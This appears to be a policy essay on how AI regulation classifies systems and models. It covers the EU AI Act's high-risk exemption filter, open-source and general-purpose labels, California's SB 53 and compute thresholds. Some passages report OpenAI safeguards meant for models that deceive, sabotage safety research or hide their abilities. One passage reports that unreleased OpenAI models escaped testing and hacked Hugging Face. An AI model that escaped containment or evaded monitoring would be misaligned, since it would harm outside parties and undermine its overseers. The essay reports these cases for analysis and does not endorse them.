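The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every system with a listed use as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 let providers argue that their systems posed no significant risk, but required them to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object. Negotiators agreed on the four conditions later that year and dropped the notification requirement.

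Supporters of the filter had a good argument, because a list of uses is a crude measure of risk. Software that sorts visa documents into folders and software that assesses whether an applicant is lying both help officials examine visa applications, but only the second is likely to cause a wrongful refusal. The Commission now defends the filter as a way to keep classification proportionate in each case.

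More than 100 civil society organisations asked lawmakers in September 2023 to remove the self-assessment option. They objected that developers would decide whether the law's main duties applied to them, and that companies which classified their systems honestly would bear costs that less scrupulous rivals avoided. Bertuzzi reported at the time that the Parliament's lawyers had warned that the conditions could exempt systems that still posed a significant risk. The notification would have answered much of this criticism, because an official would have seen each claim early on. Without it, authorities have to find doubtful claims after providers have made them.

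### Four conditions

The Commission's draft gives examples of systems on both sides of each condition.

| The system is intended to... | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) perform a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) improve the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in a finished report | Checks a finished plan and offers a substantially different one |
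| (c) detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Works out criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| (d) perform a preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions that a benefits officer needs | Recommends how to decide a particular claim |

Condition (a), for narrow procedural tasks, covers software that reorganises information without evaluating it. The Commission would exempt a system that scans visa files, converts them to text, puts each item in a fixed folder and marks exact duplicates. The same system would lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them by value or suggested what the official should do next. Condition (d) is similar but covers only work done before the assessment begins, while condition (a) also covers tasks done during it.

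The Commission's reading of condition (b) is difficult to apply. An improvement must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position, yet the Commission accepts software that flags errors in finished work. If the software flags a mistake in a refusal of benefits, and the official corrects it and pays the claimant, the claimant's position has changed. The provider could argue that the official made the change, but a provider could say that about almost any system with a human reviewer.

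Condition (c) gives software the most influence, since its findings can lead a person to reverse a decision. The Commission therefore requires that the original assessment be complete and that a person review it properly, considering both the original evidence and the software's output. The software must also give details of any discrepancy, because a warning alone is of little use to a reviewer.

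### Why profiling always defeats the exemption

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if it has a listed use, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Commission divides into three parts: the processing must be automated, it must use personal data, and its purpose must be to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement about them.

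This rule excludes much of Annex III from the filter, because many of the listed uses consist of evaluating people. A credit score is a prediction about a borrower, so its provider does not need to consider the four conditions. The filter is mostly useful for software that handles files related to a decision or checks whether past decisions were consistent.

The person profiled doesn't have to be the one the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software that finds hiring decisions that depart from company policy and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The software might meet condition (c), but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

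This means that one of the Act's own examples may not always qualify for the exemption. Recital 53 illustrates condition (c) with software that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading. If the software only flags an essay marked much lower than similar ones, it probably isn't profiling anyone. If it reports that a particular teacher is unusually harsh, it is evaluating that teacher's work, which could count as profiling.

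### One hiring tool, three designs

Suppose the CV company starts with a product that sorts job applications. Applicants for several jobs send letters and scanned CVs to one address, and a trained model finds the job code in each application and puts the application in the right folder. The system helps with recruitment, so the company assumes that Annex III covers it. But the system meets condition (a) because it only sorts documents into fixed categories using information the applicants supplied, much like the school example. It probably also meets condition (d), because nobody has started to assess the applicants. The profiling rule doesn't apply because the system handles personal data without evaluating anyone.

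This result could change if an applicant forgot the code and the model guessed which job would suit them, because the model would then be judging their abilities.

The company then adds a ranking within each folder. The Commission specifically does not count scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. The ranking isn't preparatory either, because it evaluates each applicant. There is also no completed human work for it to improve or compare with past decisions. It also predicts how well people will perform in a job, which is profiling. The product is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter approves the ranking.

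The company's third design splits the work between two modules. The first reads each CV and fills in a table with the applicant's qualifications, years of experience and skills. The second sorts the rows to put the applicants who best match the advertisement at the top. The company describes the first module as turning unstructured data into structured data, which Recital 53 lists as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the second as changing how a table is presented. The first description is fairly convincing on its own.

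Paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines prevents the company from assessing the modules separately. If several AI systems form part of a larger one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system. A module then can't rely on an exemption it could have had alone. Together, the company's modules rank applicants, so the product is high-risk, as the previous version was.

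Under paragraph 76, a procedural function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. The company's original job-code sorter may fail this test once the ranking exists, because it then determines which group each applicant competes in. If it puts an electrician's CV in the folder for accountants, the electrician will rank last. The company could therefore lose the sorter's exemption by connecting it to the ranking feature, even without changing the sorter.

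The rule is harder to apply if different companies sell the two modules and an employer connects them. Each seller could truthfully describe a limited product, and neither would have built a ranking tool. The employer might then take on the provider's duties by giving the combination a new purpose, as a school does when it uses a general chatbot for grading.

### What the provider has to write down

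Under the Commission's draft, a provider that uses the filter must prepare an assessment covering four points:

- the system's intended purpose;
- why Annex III covers it;
- which condition it meets, and why;
- why it does not profile anyone.

The provider has to complete the self-assessment before putting the system on the market and give it to national authorities on request. *Article 49* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, also requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages customers to check the database before they buy.

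A provider that claims its system is outside Annex III altogether does not have to register it or document an exemption. The CV company, for example, could say that its job-code sorter is office software with no recruitment purpose. To use the filter, it would have to state in writing that the product has a listed use. Using the filter therefore creates more evidence than the other ways out of the high-risk category, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer one of the others.

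### The dispute over registration

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed deleting the duty to register systems that their providers had assessed as not high-risk. Providers would still have written their assessments and supplied them on request, but the public would no longer have been able to see who had claimed an exemption.

The board of European data protection authorities (EDPB) and the supervisor of the EU institutions' own data processing (EDPS) opposed the deletion in January 2026. They said it would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny". The second point is persuasive because registration is a small burden for an honest provider but can draw attention to a weak claim from rivals, journalists and the people the system affects.

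European Union lawmakers kept the registration duty, which they call "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of Regulation 2026/1744, but they say its requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. The operative change is one line that deletes points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which lists what a provider must enter.

Point 7 of the earlier list, reproduced in *Annex II* by the civil liberties group Statewatch, required a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk. Point 9 required the provider to list the member states where it had made the system available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which includes the amendments, still requires an entry to contain the provider's details, the system's name, intended purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on.

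A rights group could therefore see that a company had registered a CV tool under condition (a), but not why the company thought the tool's task was narrow. Removing the summary saves little work, since the provider must still explain its reasons in the assessment. Removing the list of countries also makes the database less useful to a national authority looking for doubtful products in its own market.

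Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Their entries don't even have to state which condition for exemption the provider relied on. The people these systems affect are the least likely to find out that a provider has exempted one.

### Re-examining a provider's claim

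The European Commission's *Article 80* requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate a system's classification if it has sufficient reason to think that a system claimed to be exempt is high-risk. The authority must use the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, which gives the guidelines more weight than their non-binding status suggests.

If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline. It must also tell the Commission and the other member states if the system is used outside its own country. The provider has to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

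Under Article 80, a provider that misread condition (d) in good faith faces a fine only if it misses the deadline for complying, but one that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements is liable to a fine even if it then complies. Without the rule on circumvention, a provider could claim the exemption, sell the product until an authority objected, and only then begin to comply.

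It is hard to prove why a provider chose its classification. An email in which a manager proposes splitting a ranking tool to avoid the Act would be strong evidence, but few companies will write one. A carefully argued assessment makes a wrong classification look like an honest mistake, especially while conditions such as (b) are unclear. Like American tax courts, authorities applying Article 80 look at substance to decide whether a system is high-risk, but whether they fine the provider immediately depends on its motive.

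The Commission's AI Office will do this work instead of a national authority for some systems. The 2026 amendments make it solely responsible for many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. The office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system and fine a provider for breaking any applicable provision of the Act.

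Authorities can also affect the filter by collecting evidence of how providers use it. The Commission may add or change conditions if reliable evidence shows that Annex III covers systems without significant risk, and it must delete a condition if reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Researchers will find it harder to supply that evidence now that providers don't have to publish their reasons.

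### Early evidence on self-classification

The filter does not apply yet, so there are no exemption claims to count. The available evidence comes from an exercise that preceded the final law and from American public bodies that classify the systems they use.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under the draft Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, compared with the 5% to 15% the Commission had expected. The sample was not representative and the final conditions didn't exist yet, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Still, appliedAI found the category unclear for two in five systems even though it wasn't trying to get any of them exempted. A provider with money at stake could resolve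 many such doubts in its own favour without saying anything false.

A 2023 California law requires an inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" in state government, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In 2025 the state's Department of Technology reported that agencies had identified none. The news site CalMatters noted that California's prison system used software to score people's risk of reoffending, and that its unemployment agency had used software to flag claims as possible fraud. Because the law covers systems that only assist a decision, it is hard to see how both fell outside it. The department relied on what the agencies told it, much as the EU database will rely on providers.

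Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, certain uses of AI by US federal agencies are presumed to be "high-impact", but an agency can decide that a particular system is not, for example because its output isn't the principal basis for a decision. The agencies' public inventories include systems they presumed to be high-impact and then judged not to be. Many of these judgements may be correct, so the inventories show that officials use this option but not how often they use it wrongly.

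The Californian and federal bodies use these systems themselves, so they are closer to deployers than to providers under the AI Act. They don't lose sales if they classify a system as high-risk, and they know how their own staff use it. A vendor claiming the Article 6(3) exemption will have more to gain and may know less about how its customers use the system.

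## Labels: general-purpose, open-source, frontier, experimental

The Article 6(3) filter concerns what a system is used for, but the models inside such systems also carry labels, which developers often choose when they announce a release. Under the AI Act, a provider has fewer duties if its model is "open source", and none of the Act's duties for models if it isn't "general-purpose". Outside the Act, OpenAI and Google have used "frontier" and "experimental" to explain why they launched models without the usual safety reports.

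### What makes a model general-purpose

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", perform many tasks "competently" and fit into many products. Its provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The provider of a narrow model has none of these duties, though a system that contains the model can still be high-risk.

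The general-purpose AI category matters much less outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal concept to the AI Act. It examines the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and finds that three-quarters of the relevant binding laws and rules don't define general-purpose AI.

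"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or produce images or video from text.

The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one:

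operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 2.4 trillion. Both models would be small by current standards.

The Commission had first suggested a threshold of 10^22 operations with no condition on outputs, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the threshold because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academics and non-profits doing research, and it did not think those models represented the ones the Act should cover.

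The test can be wrong in either direction. A model below 10^23 still counts if it is unusually general, and a model above it doesn't count if its abilities are narrow. The Commission illustrates this with models trained on 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold:

| Model | Meets the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it does little else well |
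| Writes songs from a prompt that includes the lyrics | Yes, because it generates speech | No, if it does little else well |
| Plays chess | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

As with the definition of an AI system, a new name alone does not take a model out of the general-purpose category. If a company trained a broad language model and sold it as a "contract drafting engine", the model could still write code and summarise novels, and the general-purpose definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". To leave the category, the company would have to change the product itself by training a narrower model.

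Developers have more room to argue over the word "competently". In another of the Commission's examples, a sound-effects model can produce speech but can't keep it consistent through a short conversation, so the model can still be too narrow to qualify as general-purpose. A developer could similarly point to its model's poor results outside one field. The Commission sets no threshold for competence, although it may take benchmarks into account in future.

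### What "open source" removes

A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It must publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. Lawmakers reasoned that this already gives outsiders much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to provide.

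The other two duties still apply, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright. Models that pose systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

The Act doesn't define a "free and open-source licence". Yew and colleagues predicted that firms would exploit this by "open-washing", taking the benefits of the label while giving others little they can use. A firm might restrict access through sign-up forms, release a model that costs too much for most companies to run, or leave out the safety classifiers that other companies would need to offer its model in Europe.

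The best-known dispute over the open-source label concerned Meta's Llama models. Meta called them open source, and anyone who accepted its terms could download and modify them. But the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and Meta's usage policy prohibited certain applications. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said the licence did not qualify as open source. Meta replied that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions do not fit the complexity of current models.

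*Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compared more than 45 generative AI systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licensing. It found that many of the systems described as open source were at best "open weight", meaning that people could download the parameters but could not find out how the developer had trained them. The paper warned that the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems would reward developers for using the label this way.

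Meta's conduct is weak evidence of arbitrage under the AI Act, because Meta was already calling Llama open source in 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the final text. It also had commercial reasons to use the label that did not depend on the Act's open-source exemption, such as attracting outside developers and weakening rivals that charged for access.

### The Commission's licence conditions

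The Commission's guidelines address much of the licensing criticism. A provider loses the exemption if its licence withholds the right to access, use, modify or redistribute the model. Disqualifying terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, and requiring users above a certain size to get an additional licence. The Commission's example of the last is a cap on monthly active users, which closely matches the 700 million clause in Llama's licence.

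Meta's usage policy is a smaller problem, because a licence may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users.

A provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. This covers more than a price:

- requiring payment for commercial use while academics use the model free;
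- selling support without which the model wouldn't work;
- offering the model only on the provider's own site, with advertisements;
- collecting users' personal data for anything other than security.

Bird & Bird says this closes a potential loophole and reserves the exemption for non-commercial projects. That goes a little too far, because a company can still sell optional support or a premium version alongside a free model. It could probably also run a paid service if people could download the same model elsewhere for free.

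A provider can meet all the conditions without releasing its training data, although it must publish a summary of the data. The conditions therefore don't address Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's main complaint.

### Where Meta's models stand

Under the Commission's interpretation, Llama's licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption. The largest Llama 3.1 model would be ineligible under any licence, because Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the systemic-risk threshold.

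Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the 700 million clause and also gave individuals and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This might have moved some duties to other firms, because the Commission treats whoever builds a model into a European product as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. But Meta still allowed people in the EU to use products that contained the models, so its exclusion was probably too narrow to have that effect.

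None of this has had much practical effect yet. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including the Llama models Europeans could already download, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta has also become less committed to openness. In April 2026 it released a model called Muse Spark without publishing its parameters, so the model can't qualify for the open-source exemption under any licence.

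### Two launches without a safety report

Companies also use labels to interpret their own promises. In 2023, OpenAI, Google and other developers promised the White House they would publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. The promise covered only models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, so a company had to decide whether a new model qualified.

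OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report on safety tests that it usually publishes with a major model. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was "not a frontier model." OpenAI later added that the model offered no new ways to interact with it and was less intelligent than the company's o3 model.

This argument is reasonable, since a weaker model is less likely to create a new danger. But "frontier" in this sense is relative, and its meaning shifts whenever a developer releases a better model. A model that would have needed a report one year might not need one the next, even though it could do the same harm. GPT-4.1 was also better at coding than the GPT-4o model many developers were using, so it gave its customers new capabilities even if those capabilities weren't new to the industry.

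Google's "experimental" label described a model's stage of release, not its ability. In March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, as "experimental" and did not publish a report on it, known as a model card. The company said that experimental releases were a limited way to gather feedback, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

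Within days of the launch, Google offered the experimental version free to everyone who used its Gemini app. It published a model card about three weeks after the launch, earlier than it had promised, but people who used the model before then could not read the card's account of the risks first. The label "experimental" may have described Google's engineering plans accurately, but it gave little indication of how many people were exposed to the model.

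### How California defines the same words

California replaced some of these promises with a statute, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or started to (Goodwin, 2025). A developer therefore can't avoid that status by keeping its model unreleased.

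Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Larger developers, which the law identifies by revenue, must report more.

If SB 53 had applied to GPT-4.1, whether it counted as a frontier model would have depended on the amount of training computation, regardless of OpenAI's opinion that it wasn't one. The law's threshold is a fixed number, so it doesn't rise when a competitor releases a better model. Outsiders still couldn't have checked whether GPT-4.1 exceeded it, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used.

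"Deploy" means making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It doesn't include giving access for the *primary purpose* of developing or evaluating the model. This exception lets a company send an unreleased model to outside safety testers without first publishing a report. A company in Google's position could also argue that the exception applies, since Google said it wanted feedback. That argument would be weak for a free app with a mass audience, because most people use such an app to get help with something.

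The AI Act depends on a different event, "placing on the market", and the two laws treat the same conduct differently:

| What the developer does | Placed on the EU market? | Deployed under SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells access to customers | Yes | Yes |
| Puts an "experimental" model in a free public chatbot | Yes | Yes, unless development or evaluation is the primary purpose |
| Gives a safety tester access before release | Probably not | No |
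| Uses the model internally for work essential to a customer service | Yes, on the Commission's reading | No |

The last row matters because developers increasingly use their best models internally before selling them. A company could have a frontier model write its software for months without publishing a transparency report in California.

SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which according to Mayer Brown (2025) must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. A bill analysis from the California Legislature also describes assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public sees the general framework but not a report on each internal model.

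### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The first prominent complaint under these rules concerned the meaning of OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

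OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

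There is a sensible safety argument for OpenAI's reading. A model that can break into computers but loses track of long plans is less likely to escape or sabotage research. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also disclosed its interpretation when it released the model.

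The evidence on autonomy was thin. OpenAI admitted in its system card that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, including a coding benchmark. It also described the model's results in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If it had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would probably have applied even on its own reading.

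The interpretation mattered because OpenAI's existing precautions may not have been enough. The company monitored internal use of the model only after the model had acted. It acknowledged that, for the purposes of a formal safeguards report, this monitoring would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that OpenAI's framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. SB 53 would have let it do so easily. As Mayer Brown explains, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

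Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company chooses its own safety plan and can revise it, but has to follow the current version and be honest about it. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general, who can seek penalties, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

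SB 53 defines "frontier model" but leaves OpenAI to define many of the conditions that trigger the company's safeguards. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Interpreting developers' frameworks the same way would give them a reason to write precisely, but it might also encourage them to promise less.

### Models that escape during testing

In July 2026, two unreleased OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed what happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

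A month later OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The legislative session was nearly over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

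The regulation OpenAI requested would make it harder for a developer to avoid duties by describing a model as unreleased, but it would also raise costs for OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and technology could become a "moat" protecting established firms (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned a year earlier that young companies often couldn't afford such costs. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway, and the Hugging Face attack is good evidence that they are.

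## Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have tied many legal duties for AI models to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can lower that number by training the model differently, but not by declaring that the model is not "frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

### Why drafters count operations

A law based on a model's abilities can't be applied until someone can test the model. Training compute can be estimated earlier, because a developer has to reserve chips and money before a large training run begins. The AI Act relies on this early estimate. According to the European Commission, a provider should make it before the main run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Compute also reflects both a model's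 size and the amount of its training data. And because computation costs money, a high threshold excludes most universities and small companies.

The estimate of six operations for each parameter and token is usually written with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute. The model needs about two of the six operations to process the token, and the training software needs the other four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters can fall on either side of the EU's line:

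- With 15 trillion tokens, it uses 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is under the line.
- With 24 trillion tokens, it uses about 1.01 × 10^25, which is just over.

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only some of them, and only those count towards N. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time therefore needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

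A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days.

The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold, when it had actually used 1.04 × 10^25.

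### Where the thresholds are

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, compare the main thresholds and observe that the EU and US regulators chose different ones without explaining why.

| Law or rule | Threshold in operations | What it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
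| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10^25, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A ban on certain investments, with notification of others from 10^23 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, in the 2025 bill | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million, or distillation from such a model | Safety and reporting duties |

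Few other jurisdictions use a numerical threshold. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the 17 jurisdictions in their sample that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold and let an authority designate models. The other 15 rely on descriptions of the models or their outputs.

The 10^26 threshold now seems to miss many of the best models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. His statement appears in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

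If McCandlish counted compute as California does, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. The condition matters because the law counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" if it had ever started training a larger model, but SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models.

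When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" and warned that it might not cover some powerful models. Schwab and colleagues used the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and left out France and Canada because outside estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below it. By that measure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not count as frontier models either.

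### What counts towards the total

Yew and colleagues predicted "FLOP-gaming", in which developers build models that stay under 10^25 FLOP but carry as much risk as those above it. A month after their paper appeared, the European Commission published rules for counting compute. Under these rules, a provider should count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

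| Computation | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| The main training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns from through distillation | No |
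| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |
| Running the finished model for customers | No |

All operations count equally, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise arithmetic.

**Distillation** is the largest gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, 20 times the EU's threshold, and uses 500 billion parameters for each token. The teacher generates two trillion tokens of private training text. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10^24 operations to the student's total. The student has 40 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens in all, which adds another 3.6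 × 10^24. Its total is 5.6 × 10^24, a little over half the threshold.

The developer would have good reason to distill the model even without any law, because the student needs less than a tenth of the teacher's computation for each token and is much cheaper to run. A small model's existence is therefore poor evidence of regulatory arbitrage. The New York bill explicitly covers distilled models, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn see as lawmakers catching up with new training methods. Such a rule has to specify how much copying counts, because developers can easily train on text generated by other models without intending to copy those models.

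The exception for public synthetic data is easier to exploit, because a developer could publish its synthetic text and stop counting the operations that produced it. The Commission made the exception because nobody can reliably tell such text from the rest of the public internet. Publishing would give competitors the data for free, which should discourage most developers from doing it only to lower their compute total.

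Better data and designs reduce the compute a training run actually uses. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as ordinary models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For a model of the same size, using a sixth as many tokens would cut a run from 3 × 10^25 operations to 5 × 10^24. No counting rule counts the compute saved, and the Commission expressly leaves out of the total any research that helps only by teaching engineers more efficient methods. Developers want these savings regardless of the law, but the threshold still becomes less effective as they find more of them.

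Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers might stop training ordinary models at the threshold and sell them while they are more error-prone and biased. This seems less likely, since a developer that did so would have a worse product than its rivals and would do better to improve its data. A model that has trained less is also usually less capable of the things that led lawmakers to set a threshold.

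**Computation used to run a finished model** doesn't count toward the training total either. A developer can let the model reason at length before it answers. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 1.4 × 10^16 to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one can't. The training that teaches a model to reason this way does count. Customers pay for better answers, so developers had a commercial reason to use this method too.

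**Splitting the training** is a poor way for a single company to stay under a compute threshold, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main run as work on the same model, even after release. A company that trains two models with 6 × 10^24 operations each and merges their parameters would also have to report at least 1.2 × 10^25 operations, not just those from one run.

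Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could spread training across many devices and then plausibly claim not to know the total compute. This claim is weak if a company trains one model in several data centres, because the company still knows the model's parameter count and the amount of training data, and can estimate the compute from them. The claim is more plausible in federated learning, where the training data stays on other people's devices and the developer may not know how much data each device processed.

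### When another company continues the training

Many companies start from someone else's model. It would make little sense to hold a hospital software company responsible for an entire open model because it fine-tuned that model on medical notes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute counts as an indication of such a change.

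For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier could use up to 10^25. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a much lower limit.

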